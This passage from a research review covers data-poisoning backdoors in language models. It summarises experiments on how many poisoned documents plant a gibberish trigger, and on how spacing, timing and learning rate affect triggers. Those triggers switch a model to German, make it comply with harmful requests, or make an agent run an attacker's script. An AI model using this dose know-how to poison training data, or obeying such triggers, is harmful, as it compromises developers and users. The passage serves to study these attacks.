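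Wang and colleagues tested this by damaging their Wikipedia texts. When they added 12 more copies of each text's last ten tokens, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8, and no text's perplexity rose. A language model soon picks up a repeated pattern and assigns a high probability to the rest of it. Researchers have seen the same thing in unedited model output. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) describes looping output with surprisingly low perplexity. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model Zhang and colleagues chose, as the judge and found that its scores did not match the coherence of the text.

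This could affect how some backdoors are measured. A model that Zhang and colleagues had poisoned to obey harmful requests responded to its trigger by repeating the phrase "More Brash and Claiming about Whether There Is or Can Be So". A user would call that gibberish, but a judge might well give a long run of it a perplexity below 100. The gibberish documents teach a model to produce varied random tokens, which have high perplexity, so repetition is more likely to make researchers miss a broken output than report a backdoor that isn't there.

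As a precaution, researchers often also report token entropy, which measures how varied the tokens within a text are. Loops of a few words stand out because their entropy is low. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) notes that entropy catches these extreme cases, but that small differences in entropy can reverse the ranking of models by perplexity.

Franca and Tong got good scores on both perplexity and token entropy with a program that just repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in a corpus, in order of frequency. The output begins with a comma and "the" and never forms a sentence. Its perplexity under GPT-2-large was 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text, and its token entropy was higher than that of the real text. But the output scored only 0.004 on MAUVE, which compares a whole set of outputs with a set of human-written texts, while a trained text generator scored 0.896 and real text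 scored 1.

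## Pretraining from scratch: how many poisoned documents are needed

To find the smallest amount of poisoned data that works, researchers have to pretrain a separate model for each amount they test. Pretraining is expensive, so the evidence on gibberish backdoors comes mainly from two experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested four poisoning rates in a corpus of fixed size. A year later, Souly and colleagues tested three numbers of poisoned documents in corpora of eight sizes.

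### Four poisoning rates in one corpus

Zhang and colleagues used the code and architecture of OLMo, an open-source family of language models. They trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma, the OLMo training corpus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the gibberish attack had worked on up to 100% of prompts. They then pretrained all five sizes again at rates of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%.

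The researchers tested the models only after post-training, which was supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With 0.01% of tokens poisoned, the results were similar to those at 0.1% for every model size. The backdoor was still clearly present at 0.001%. The researchers don't claim a clear effect at 0.0001%, or one token in a million.

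It is uncertain how sharp this limit is, because they seem to have trained only one model for each combination of size and poisoning rate. They planned to release 105 checkpoints, exactly one for each combination of seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training. Researchers usually repeat a run with a new random seed, a number that determines things like the model's initial parameters, to see how much the outcome depends on chance. Chance matters most near a threshold, where a model may learn the backdoor in one run but not in another.

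Model size did not clearly explain the gibberish results. Zhang and colleagues thought this might be because none of their models was fully trained. The models also differed greatly in how much training text they had for their size, from about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest, eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, to about 14 for the largest.

### Why a single corpus size is not enough

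In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a poisoning rate of 0.001% is 1 million tokens. The result could therefore mean that the attacker needs to poison 0.001% of the data, or that the attacker needs about a million poisoned tokens regardless of how much other data there is. Both rules predict the same outcome for all 20 poisoned models.

The two rules differ only for corpora of other sizes. For a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, the first rule requires 10 million poisoned tokens, while the second still requires 1 million. Testing more poisoning rates in the same corpus would locate the threshold more precisely but would not help show which rule is correct.

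Larger models are normally trained on larger corpora, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of corpus size. Souly and colleagues point out that the extra clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. If these two effects cancelled out, the required number of poisoned documents would look constant even though the amount of clean data mattered. A good experiment therefore also has to vary the amount of data while keeping the model the same size.

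### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, giving 24 configurations. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

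The table gives the poisoning rate for every configuration in poisoned tokens per million, calculated from the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. Souly and colleagues themselves report two of these rates, both for 250 documents: 0.0035% (35 per million) for the 600-million-parameter model on standard data, and 0.00016% (1.6 per million) for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents | 250 documents | 500 documents |
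|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half data | 6 billion | 28 | 70 | 140 |
| 600M | 12 billion | 14 | 35 | 70 |
| 600M, double data | 24 billion | 7 | 17.5 | 35 |
| 2B, half data | 20 billion | 8.4 | 21 | 42 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 4.2 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 2B, double data | 80 billion | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.65 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the largest model's training data contained about one per billion tokens. To match the earlier study's 0.1% poisoning rate in this corpus, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

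### Number or rate?

None of the models trained on 100 poisoned documents learned the backdoor. Models of all four sizes learned it with 250 or 500 documents, and by the end of training the trigger raised each model's perplexity by more than 200, above the success threshold of 50.

A single threshold for the rate cannot explain this pattern. The attack failed on the smallest model trained on half the data, with 100 poisoned documents at a rate of 28 per million. It worked on the largest model with 250 poisoned documents, at a rate 17 times lower (1.6 per million).

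Model size alone doesn't explain why the attack can succeed at a lower poisoning rate, because this also happened between models of the same size in the runs with half and double data. Among the models with 600 million parameters, the attack failed at 28 poisoned documents per million (100 documents, half data) but worked at 17.5 per million (250 documents, double data). Among those with 2 billion, it failed at 8.4 per million and worked at 5.3. In both cases, the attack succeeded with the corpus that had more poisoned documents, even though its rate was lower.

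These gaps are not very large, and a fourfold difference in data is a modest test of dilution. But the curves recorded during training also suggest that dilution has little effect. Anthropic's charts plot perplexity against the number of poisoned documents the model has been trained on so far. For the 600-million-parameter models, perplexity rises sharply after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the corpus has 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. For the 2-billion-parameter models, it rises sharply after about 100 to 200, again in all three corpora. If dilution had mattered much, the rise should have come later in the larger corpora.

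The two largest models were each trained with only one corpus size, but the different doses allow a similar comparison. A 13-billion-parameter model reaches the 125th poisoned document after about 65 billion tokens if its corpus contains 500 of them, and after about 130 billion if it contains 250. Perplexity began to rise steeply after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both cases, so doubling the clean text between them made little difference.

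### How the backdoor appears during training

The backdoor does not build up steadily from the first poisoned document. With 250 documents, the triggered and ordinary outputs of all four sizes on standard data were about equally predictable for most of the first half of training. Then the curves turned upward, at different times:

| Model | Start of the rise (share of training) | Documents seen by then | Rise in perplexity late in training |
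|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | about 75% | about 190 | about 240, at the end |
| 2B | about 45% | about 110 | between 410 and 520 |
| 7B and 13B | about 55 to 60% | about 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The second column is read from Anthropic's chart, and the third is the second multiplied by 250. The researchers placed the documents at random, so a model halfway through training might have seen more or fewer than 125. But the standard deviation is only about eight documents, which is too small to explain why the smallest model started so much later than the 2-billion-parameter one.

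For the smallest model, 250 documents may have been barely enough, since it learned the backdoor last and showed the weakest effect at the end. There was no steady trend with size, however, as the 2-billion-parameter model was ahead of both larger ones. Across the model sizes, the number of documents needed before the rise varied by less than a factor of two, while the amount of clean data grew more than twentyfold. If the poisoning rate had been decisive and the smallest model needed 190 documents, the largest would have needed about 4,000.

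With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for the four model sizes are much closer together. All four rose between about 25% and 55% of the way through training, then fluctuated between roughly 300 and 630 and finished between 355 and 460. Doubling the number of documents from 250 made the backdoor appear earlier but did not strengthen the final effect for the larger models, which finished at about the same level or slightly higher with 250. Once a model has learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, further examples seem to add little.

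The heights of the curves are less reliable than their timing. Anthropic's charts are inconsistent for the 2-billion-parameter model on standard data. One shows an increase in perplexity of more than 400 after the backdoor has formed, while another shows a total perplexity of only about 200 to 320. Both values are well above the threshold, so the conclusion is the same, but the difference between them is larger than most of the differences between model sizes.

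### How consistent the runs were

Each curve is an average over three seeds, and its shaded band runs from the lowest to the highest of the three. With 500 poisoned documents, the bands for all model sizes overlapped throughout training, but they overlapped less with 250. Souly and colleagues found that the link between the number of poisoned documents seen and attack success became more consistent as models got larger.

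Three runs per configuration give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. If a dose failed one time in five, all three runs would still succeed about half the time. The 24 runs with 250 documents are more convincing together, because a dose with that failure rate would succeed in all of them only about once in 200 tries. This assumes the chance of success is the same in every configuration, which may not be true of the smallest model.

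The attack starts to work somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, but no run tested a total within that range. The early stages of the longer runs suggest a minimum between about 110 and 190. However, if a model were trained on only 150 poisoned documents in total, the last of them would come at the very end of training, leaving no time for the effect to grow.

### What "near-constant" allows

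Souly and colleagues call the number of poisoned documents needed "near-constant", and the doses they tested give a rough upper limit on its growth. The backdoor took more than 100 documents in the smallest corpus, which had 6 billion tokens, and no more than 250 in the largest, which had 260 billion. The number needed therefore grew by less than a factor of 2.5 while the corpus grew by a factor of about 43.

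Suppose the requirement follows a power law, so that it is proportional to *Dᵇ*, where *D* is the number of training tokens. Then

*b* < ln 2.5 / ln 43 ≈ 0.24.

The study does not extrapolate to a corpus of 26 trillion tokens, 100 times its largest, but its results suggest that an attacker would need at most about 770 documents there. Keeping the poisoning rate of the 13-billion-parameter model would take 25,000. The power law may not hold over another factor of 100, and a much larger model may behave differently. But even if "near-constant" is read fairly pessimistically for the attacker, the number of documents remains small.

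Souly and colleagues also conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to put malicious text while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes. Their experiments support the claim about the number of documents, but they did not test whether it is easier to insert malicious text into a larger training set.

### The two experiments in tokens

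One study gives the dose as a rate and the other as a number of documents. Converting both to poisoned tokens makes them easier to compare.

| Poisoned tokens | Zhang and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0001%: no clear effect | |
| 168,000 | | 100 documents: failed |
| 420,000 | | 250 documents: worked |
| 840,000 | | 500 documents: worked |
| 1 million | 0.001%: clear effect | |
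| 10 million | 0.01%: about as strong as 0.1% | |
| 100 million | 0.1%: up to 100% of replies | |

The threshold lies between 100,000 and 1 million tokens in the first study, and between 168,000 and 420,000 in the second. The second range falls inside the first, so the experiments agree as far as they can be compared. This is a weak test because the first range spans a factor of ten, and the true thresholds could differ several-fold without changing the table.

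The two studies' thresholds are unlikely to be identical, because their setups differ in ways that should matter. Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training and in an unfamiliar chat format, a harder test that should raise the threshold. On the other hand, their documents consisted almost entirely of the trigger and random text, whereas each document in the 2025 study used some of its tokens for an ordinary opening. The studies also defined success differently and may have used different tokenizers, in which case their token counts are not quite comparable.

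The two studies agree less closely on the number of documents needed. Each reply in the simulated chats was 256 bytes long. If the tokenizer produced at most one token per byte, a whole chat, including the format markers and a short trigger, had no more than about 300 tokens. The lowest dose used by Zhang and colleagues would then have contained at least 330 chats, yet it had no clear effect, while 250 of the longer documents were enough in the study a year later. The tougher test may explain the difference, but so may the length of the documents.

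Neither team varied the length of its gibberish documents while keeping their number fixed, so their experiments cannot show whether the attack's success depends on the number of documents, the number of poisoned tokens or the number of training steps that include poisoned data. The figure of 250 comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens and may not hold for much shorter ones, such as documents of 200 tokens.

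### Can 250 documents poison a model of any size?

Anthropic published the result under the headline "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size", which Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned* quotes. On the website of an Oxford research group that took part, Souly and colleagues describe the backdoor as possible "regardless of model size or training data volume". The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* also uses the phrase "regardless of model size", but then gives the range of sizes that the team trained.

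Fortune (2025) wrongly reported that the same small number of bad files had affected "the largest models on the market". The researchers pretrained their own models for the gibberish experiment, and the largest had 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues, whose largest model had 4 billion, describe frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, as orders of magnitude larger.

The claim holds well for this backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. For larger models it is an extrapolation, and Anthropic says in its own post that it is unclear how far the trend will hold. Birchtree's writer, who had seen people share the post as proof that language models are fundamentally flawed, noticed that the text was more cautious than the headline.

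The extrapolation also involves a change of architecture. All 72 models were dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on attacks against software agents, points out that frontier models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If the text before the trigger varies, different experts may process different poisoned documents, so each expert might be trained on only some of the examples. Neither gibberish study trained a mixture-of-experts model, so it is unknown whether this raises the number of documents needed.

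Developers also sometimes train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues went no higher than 40, and reached 40 only for their two smaller model sizes. Zhang and colleagues trained a 604-million-parameter model on 166 tokens per parameter, and it still learned the backdoor from a million poisoned tokens. But that is more than twice the number of tokens in 250 poisoned documents, so it doesn't show that 250 would be enough.

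A claim about models of "any size" should also cover small ones. The 600-million-parameter model was the slowest to learn the backdoor, and the gibberish experiments included no smaller models. If 250 documents stop being enough at some size, that size could as easily be at the bottom of the range as at the top.

According to Fortune, the researchers stress that the gibberish backdoor is harmless and unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. This judgement is mainly about the behaviour, not about whether the backdoor would work there. Talking nonsense after `<SUDO>` is a nuisance, whereas leaking private data after a trigger would be dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that the result makes data pipeline poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex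 policy for stealing data.

### Replications and related experiments

As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a repeat of either gibberish experiment, and no poisoning experiment seems to have pretrained a model above 13 billion parameters from scratch. The 2025 study is a partial replication, since it uses new documents and new models to reproduce the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues introduced. However, the two teams were not independent, because Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies.

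The amount of computing required is an obvious reason. By the common estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token, the nine models with 13 billion parameters used almost three quarters of the computing for all 72. A Chinchilla-optimal model ten times larger also needs ten times the data, so each run takes about 100 times as much computing. Souly and colleagues also chose not to release code or data that might help attackers, so another team would have to rebuild the experiment from the published description. Zhang and colleagues did plan to release their code and models.

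Two studies from 2026 come closest to extending this work. Both pretrain models from scratch with different amounts of poisoned data, but neither uses gibberish as the target output.

Hu and colleagues, a team that again includes Rando and Carlini, tried to make a software agent download and run an attacker's script whenever a trigger appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them as agents. For the largest model and a trigger made of rare characters, they lowered the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.0005%. The lower rate amounted to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. They then tested the resulting agent on about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, with 32 attempts at each. At least one attempt contained the malicious command on only 1.4% of the prompts.

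That dose has ten times as many documents as the usual 250 and slightly more tokens. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agent had been through long, clean post-training and the models of Souly and colleagues had not. The result is still a good reason not to apply the 250 figure to more complicated behaviour.

The experiment provides little evidence about how success varies with dose. Success was 20.0% at a rate of 0.1%, but only 0.8% at 0.01%, lower than the 1.4% at the much smaller dose. On 1,000 prompts, the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is about six prompts, and Hu and colleagues attribute it to noise because they ran the lower rates with a single seed. The 20.0% was also the highest result from three seeds at 0.1%, and the lowest was 3.8%.

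In their main experiment, the backdoor succeeded more often in larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, success with the rare trigger rose from 2.1% for the smallest model to 4.0% for the middle one and 10.5% for the largest. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% and 92.7%. All the models had the same amount of clean and poisoned data, so the difference is due to size rather than dose. This suggests that larger models may be easier to poison with this kind of behaviour, at least up to 4 billion parameters. Results again varied widely between seeds, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle size with the file-path trigger, so experiments with one run per condition can be misleading.

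The other study fits less well with the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models prefer one company to another, such as Boeing to Airbus, without any trigger. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. Before fine-tuning, the effect at a given rate was roughly the same across model sizes, most clearly at the higher rates.

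At a fixed poisoning rate, the largest of these models was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. At 0.001%, for instance, the largest got about 520,000 poisoned tokens and the smallest about 26,000. If the absolute amount alone mattered, the bias should have grown with model size, unless it had already reached its ceiling in the smallest model. One would expect a stable effect if the share of the data mattered.

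Competition from clean text probably explains the difference. A larger corpus adds little that contradicts the documents about `<SUDO>`, but it does contain more about Boeing and Airbus, some of which favors Airbus. This is an inference from comparing the studies, none of which tested it directly. If it is right, the near-constant number applies best to triggers that rarely appear in clean data, and an attacker who wants a well-known name to trigger gibberish may need more documents as the corpus grows.

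## Shorter training runs: spacing, timing and learning rate

Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random in all 72 of their pretraining runs, so those runs can't show whether it matters that the documents arrive close together, early or late, or when the learning rate is high. Testing each factor from scratch would have meant paying for dozens more pretraining runs. The researchers instead used the cheaper methods of resuming a public model's pretraining from saved checkpoints and fine-tuning finished chat models.

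The backdoors in these shorter runs made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. None produced gibberish, so applying the results to gibberish backdoors is an inference. The inference is fairly natural where the shorter runs agree with the full gibberish runs, as they do on the importance of the poison count, and weaker where only the German or harmful-request backdoors provide evidence.

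### Resuming a saved model

The resumed runs used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose developers published their code and checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They also published the optimizer states, running records of past gradients that the training program uses to set the size of each step. These let Souly and colleagues continue training almost as if it had never stopped.

Pythia's full pretraining took 143,000 gradient steps, each on a batch of about 2.1 million tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens). A 300-step run uses about 0.2% of that compute, so nine such runs use less than 2%.

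Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, saved money another way, by running ten unrelated experiments at once while pretraining a single model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. One experiment repeated two of the attacks from Zhang and colleagues, gibberish and repeating the prompt, using about 0.1% of the tokens. They count it as a successful replication. This is a partial exception to the lack of independent replications of the gibberish work. It confirms that the attack works at a high dose but doesn't test how small the dose can be.

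A shared run like this could in principle include several gibberish triggers, each with its own spacing. But Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may affect one another.

### How tightly the poison is packed

Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia from step 71,000, about halfway through pretraining. They varied the density of poisoned samples within each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and the frequency of poisoned batches (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The table gives the number of poisoned samples a model would train on in 100 steps of each mixture, calculated from the batch size.

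| Density | Every step (100 poisoned batches) | Every second step (50) | Every fifth step (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,240 | 5,120 | 2,048 |
| 25% | 25,600 | 12,800 | 5,120 |
| 50% | 51,200 | 25,600 | 10,240 |

For a given density, the frequency of poisoned batches made almost no difference to how many poisoned samples a model needed to learn the German switch. A model given a poisoned batch only every fifth step took longer to learn it, but needed about the same number of poisoned samples. When the researchers plotted success against the number of poisoned samples seen, the results from different mixtures largely overlapped.

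The reported poisoning rates in this comparison range from 0.1% to 5.0%. The nine mixtures work out at 2% to 50% of samples, so the comparison presumably included sparser mixtures or counted the poison differently.

Density did matter, since models trained at a higher density needed more poisoned samples to reach the same success rate. They took slightly fewer steps, but not few enough to offset the extra poison in each step. In the table, a density of 10% at every step and a density of 50% at every fifth step both deliver 10,240 poisoned samples in 100 steps. The first mixture, which spreads them over 100 gradient steps instead of 20, makes better use of them.

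### The gradient-step hypothesis

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. If so, packing more poison into each batch wastes some of it, because the same number of poisoned samples produces fewer poisoned steps. "Sequential" must mean that each poisoned step starts from a model already updated on the earlier ones. The steps don't have to be back to back, since clean batches in between did no harm.

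They offer this as a hypothesis and don't spell out a mechanism. The simplest picture of training would not predict it. In a batch of *B* samples, of which *k* are poisoned, the gradient is

*g* = (*k*/*B*) *g*ₚ + (1 − *k*/*B*) *g*꜀,

where *g*ₚ is the average gradient of the poisoned samples and *g*꜀ that of the clean ones. If each step simply moved the parameters in proportion to *g*, five times as many poisoned samples would push five times as hard, and one dense batch would do about as much as five sparse ones.

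This proportion doesn't hold in real training, for two reasons. The usual optimizers, such as Adam, divide each step by a measure of how large recent gradients have been, so a gradient five times as large doesn't move the parameters five times as far. The program also computes the gradients of all the samples in a batch from the same parameters, so the 500th poisoned sample in a batch mostly repeats the correction from the first few, whereas a sample in a later batch can correct what is still wrong after the update.

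In a realistic attack, the distinction between the number of poisoned documents and the number of poisoned steps would hardly matter, because almost every poisoned document would get a gradient step to itself. If the full pretraining runs used batches of about the same size as Pythia's, then with 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, about one batch in 500 would contain one. Even in the densest case, 500 documents in 6 billion tokens, it would be about one batch in six. The two numbers are therefore nearly the same in the full gibberish runs, so those runs can't separate them.

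Results from Clarke and colleagues complicate the hypothesis. In the experiment that used lists of numbers to make a model answer Michael in German, they held the data fixed at 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, went through it ten times, and changed only the batch size, with three runs for each:

| Batch size | Poisoned examples per batch, on average | Highest rate of German answers |
|---|---|---|
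| 16, 32 or 64 | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0% in all nine runs |
| 128 | 0.64 | 30% in one run, 0% in the other two |
| 256 | 1.27 | 24% in two runs, 2% in the third |

With batches of 16, nearly every poisoned example has its own gradient step, which gives about 1.7 times as many poisoned steps as batches of 256. The model still did not learn the backdoor. If only the number of poisoned steps mattered, the smallest batches should have worked best.

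The difference is most likely due to the strength of the signal. A list of numbers carries only a faint trace of the model that generated it, and several examples may have to reinforce each other in one batch before that trace stands out from the clean data. German text after a trigger is a much stronger signal, and so is gibberish. The gibberish backdoor formed in full pretraining with far less than one poisoned document per batch, so it doesn't need that reinforcement. Even the faint signal depended less on density when there were more poisoned examples. With 1,500 of them, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples.

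The same experiments show that a repeated example can count about as much as a new one. Models that saw 50,000 different poisoned examples once ended at 84% on average. Models that saw 5,000 examples ten times each, over almost the same number of steps, ended at 72% in one set of runs and 77% in another. If this held in pretraining, a developer who included an attacker's pages twice would nearly double the effective number of poisoned examples. Repeating gibberish has a limit, because a model that sees the same random text often enough can start to memorize it.

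### How much clean training came before

To test whether models become harder to poison as they process more clean text, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 on ten batches each, made up entirely of poisoned samples. The last checkpoint had seen about 298 billion tokens, four times as many as the first. They trained all three at the low learning rate Pythia had reached by step 142,000, so that only the amount of earlier training would differ.

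All three checkpoints had a high attack success rate after about four batches. When the researchers repeated the test with each checkpoint's original learning rate, it took roughly the same number of batches to reach this, although the results from step 35,000, where the learning rate was highest, were noisier.

This is good evidence that a long history of clean training doesn't protect a model against a large number of poisoned samples. But the test can't easily show whether some checkpoints need more poisoned samples than others. Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned samples, and a checkpoint that needed 200 would look much the same as one that needed 800, since both would get enough within the first batch. The test also starts a quarter of the way through pretraining, so it leaves out the stage when a model is still learning basic grammar.

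*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) used checkpoints in a similar way for harmless facts, inserting new ones into the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, the first encounter with a fact had the largest immediate effect, and later encounters all had roughly the same, smaller effect. If poison worked like this, its effect would build up a little with every document. The gibberish curves stay flat and then climb suddenly, but that may partly reflect how they were measured. A small shift in the model's probabilities after the trigger may leave the sampled text readable, and perplexity magnifies the later part of the change.

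### Doses in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold and repeat each run several times. Souly and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the model on ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests followed by the trigger, with answers that complied. The trigger was the same three Latin-sounding words as in the Pythia runs.

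The experiments used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, with five runs of each combination. The number of poisoned samples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and the amount of clean data had very little effect. One model examined more closely, with 100 poisoned samples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and with none that lacked it.

For every poisoned sample, the training data also included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. These pairs teach the model that whether to refuse or comply depends only on the trigger. Because the number of refusals rose with the number of poisoned samples, the experiment can't separate their effects. An attacker who controlled only the poisoned samples would have to rely on the developer's own safety data for the refusals.

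The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again mattered little, but the model needed more poisoned samples than Llama did. OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models, so the cause could be the learning rate, the model's size or a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

They then used the same service to plant the language switch. They took questions and answers in English, added the trigger to some questions, and replaced the answers to those questions with German translations written by GPT-3.5-Turbo itself. The datasets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. At every size, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. Because of the cost, most results for the largest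 dataset come from single runs, so small differences between the sizes would be hard to see.

The batch size in these runs was 1, so 50 to 90 poisoned samples meant 50 to 90 gradient steps. Pythia learned the same kind of switch in about four steps when every batch was fully poisoned, but those steps used about 4,000 samples. The models and learning rates differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results are consistent with a trade-off: more poison per step reduces the number of steps needed, but increases the total number of samples by a larger factor. Neither a sample count nor a step count alone would give a threshold that holds across training setups.

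Some evidence from the later stages of training doesn't point to a fixed count. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor through the preference data used in reinforcement learning and failed when less than about 5% of it was poisoned. This doesn't contradict the fine-tuning results, because a minimum rate in a dataset of one size is also a minimum number. But 5% of a large dataset is many samples, so a few hundred may not be enough at every stage.

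### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each gradient step. OpenAI's service lets customers adjust it with a multiplier, and Souly and colleagues tried values from 1 to 16 on the language switch with 1,000 training examples. The attack needed 90 poisoned samples to exceed 80% success at a multiplier of 1, but only 20 at a multiplier of 16.

A sixteenfold increase in the learning rate thus cut the number of poisoned samples needed by a factor of 4.5. Larger steps only partly replace repeated ones, roughly as one would expect from the gradient-step hypothesis. If planting the backdoor only required moving the parameters a certain total distance, the number should have fallen by a factor of 16, to about six. The effect also appeared in Llama, where lower learning rates required more poisoned samples in a dataset of 10,000.

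This makes it hard to apply any single figure for the dose to another model. Changing the learning rate within a plausible range altered the requirement far more than changing the amount of clean data a hundredfold. The optimizer can matter too. Clarke and colleagues found that their German backdoor never appeared in Google's Gemma-3-4b-it when they used plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Nobody has published a comparable test for gibberish in pretraining, so the figure of 250 documents reflects the training settings that Souly and colleagues chose as well as the attack.

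Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. Bordt and Pawelczyk, for example, reduced theirs to zero over the last 10,000 of 100,000 steps. A poisoned document at the very end of such a run can hardly change the model.

### Early, late or evenly spread

Souly and colleagues also tested the order of the data in the Llama experiment. They either mixed the harmful-request data (both the poisoned samples and their matching refusals) evenly with the rest or put all of it at the beginning or the end.

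| Placement | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | Most successful | Most successful |
| All at the end | Works with about 100 poisoned samples, fails with 20 | Ineffective |
| All at the beginning | The text and the captions disagree | Mostly ineffective |

The appendix text and the chart captions disagree about small doses of poison placed early in fine-tuning. In the text, the researchers write that 20 poisoned samples are enough at the beginning but not at the end, which they call surprising. In the captions, they describe poison at the beginning as "mostly ineffective". Both statements could be true if 20 early samples leave a weak backdoor that is still stronger than the one 20 late samples produce. The text partly supports this reading, because the researchers write there that later clean training doesn't completely remove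 the backdoor. But the wording doesn't confirm it, so quoting the claim that 20 early samples are enough without the captions could mislead.

They argue that 20 late samples failed because the clean fine-tuning beforehand somehow made the backdoor harder to learn. In support, they note that late poison worked at smaller doses when there were 1,000 training examples in total than when there were 10,000. Earlier clean training made no difference for Pythia, but the doses may explain the contrast. Pythia got thousands of poisoned samples, so a resistance that stops 20 samples could easily have gone unnoticed. Llama, too, learned the backdoor from late poison when there were 100 samples or more.

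Putting all the poison in one place also reduces the number of gradient steps that include it. The batch size was 32, so 20 poisoned samples and their 20 refusals fill little more than one batch. Spread evenly over 10,000 examples, the same 20 samples would fall in about 20 batches. With 100 poisoned samples, a concentrated block spans about six batches. The gradient-step hypothesis therefore predicts that a small block fails and a larger one works, wherever the block is. It explains why even spreading did best and why late placement needed a larger dose. It doesn't explain any advantage of early over late placement, because both blocks span the same number of batches.

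Late poison fails under a falling learning rate because the steps are tiny by then, as Souly and colleagues point out. If the rate falls linearly to zero, its average over the last 200 of 10,000 examples is only 1% of its starting value. Early poison arrives when the steps are large, but all the clean training comes afterwards, and enough of it wears the backdoor away.

Timing has been studied on a larger scale for memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages from its training data. *Hubble* (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserted the same test passages during different parts of training. The finished model had not memorised the passages when they appeared only in the first quarter. Placing them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them evenly throughout. This differs from the Llama result, but a quarter of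 this training is 25 billion tokens, enough for a great many separate gradient steps.

*Hubble* also reports a result that conflicts with the idea that a fixed number of documents has the same effect as the corpus grows. It put the same passages into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each. On nearly all the tests, the model trained on the larger corpus had memorised less for the same number of repetitions. In the gibberish runs, by contrast, a fourfold change in corpus size had little influence on when the backdoor appeared.

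A memorised passage consists of many specific details, and the model can forget each of them between one encounter and the next. A gibberish backdoor is a single rule, so there is less to forget, and clean text hardly ever contradicts it. This plausibly explains the different results, but no experiment has tested both tasks in the same models. If the explanation is wrong and spacing does slowly weaken gibberish backdoors, the effect would most likely appear in corpora much larger than 260 billion tokens.

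## Theory: why the number of documents can matter more than their share

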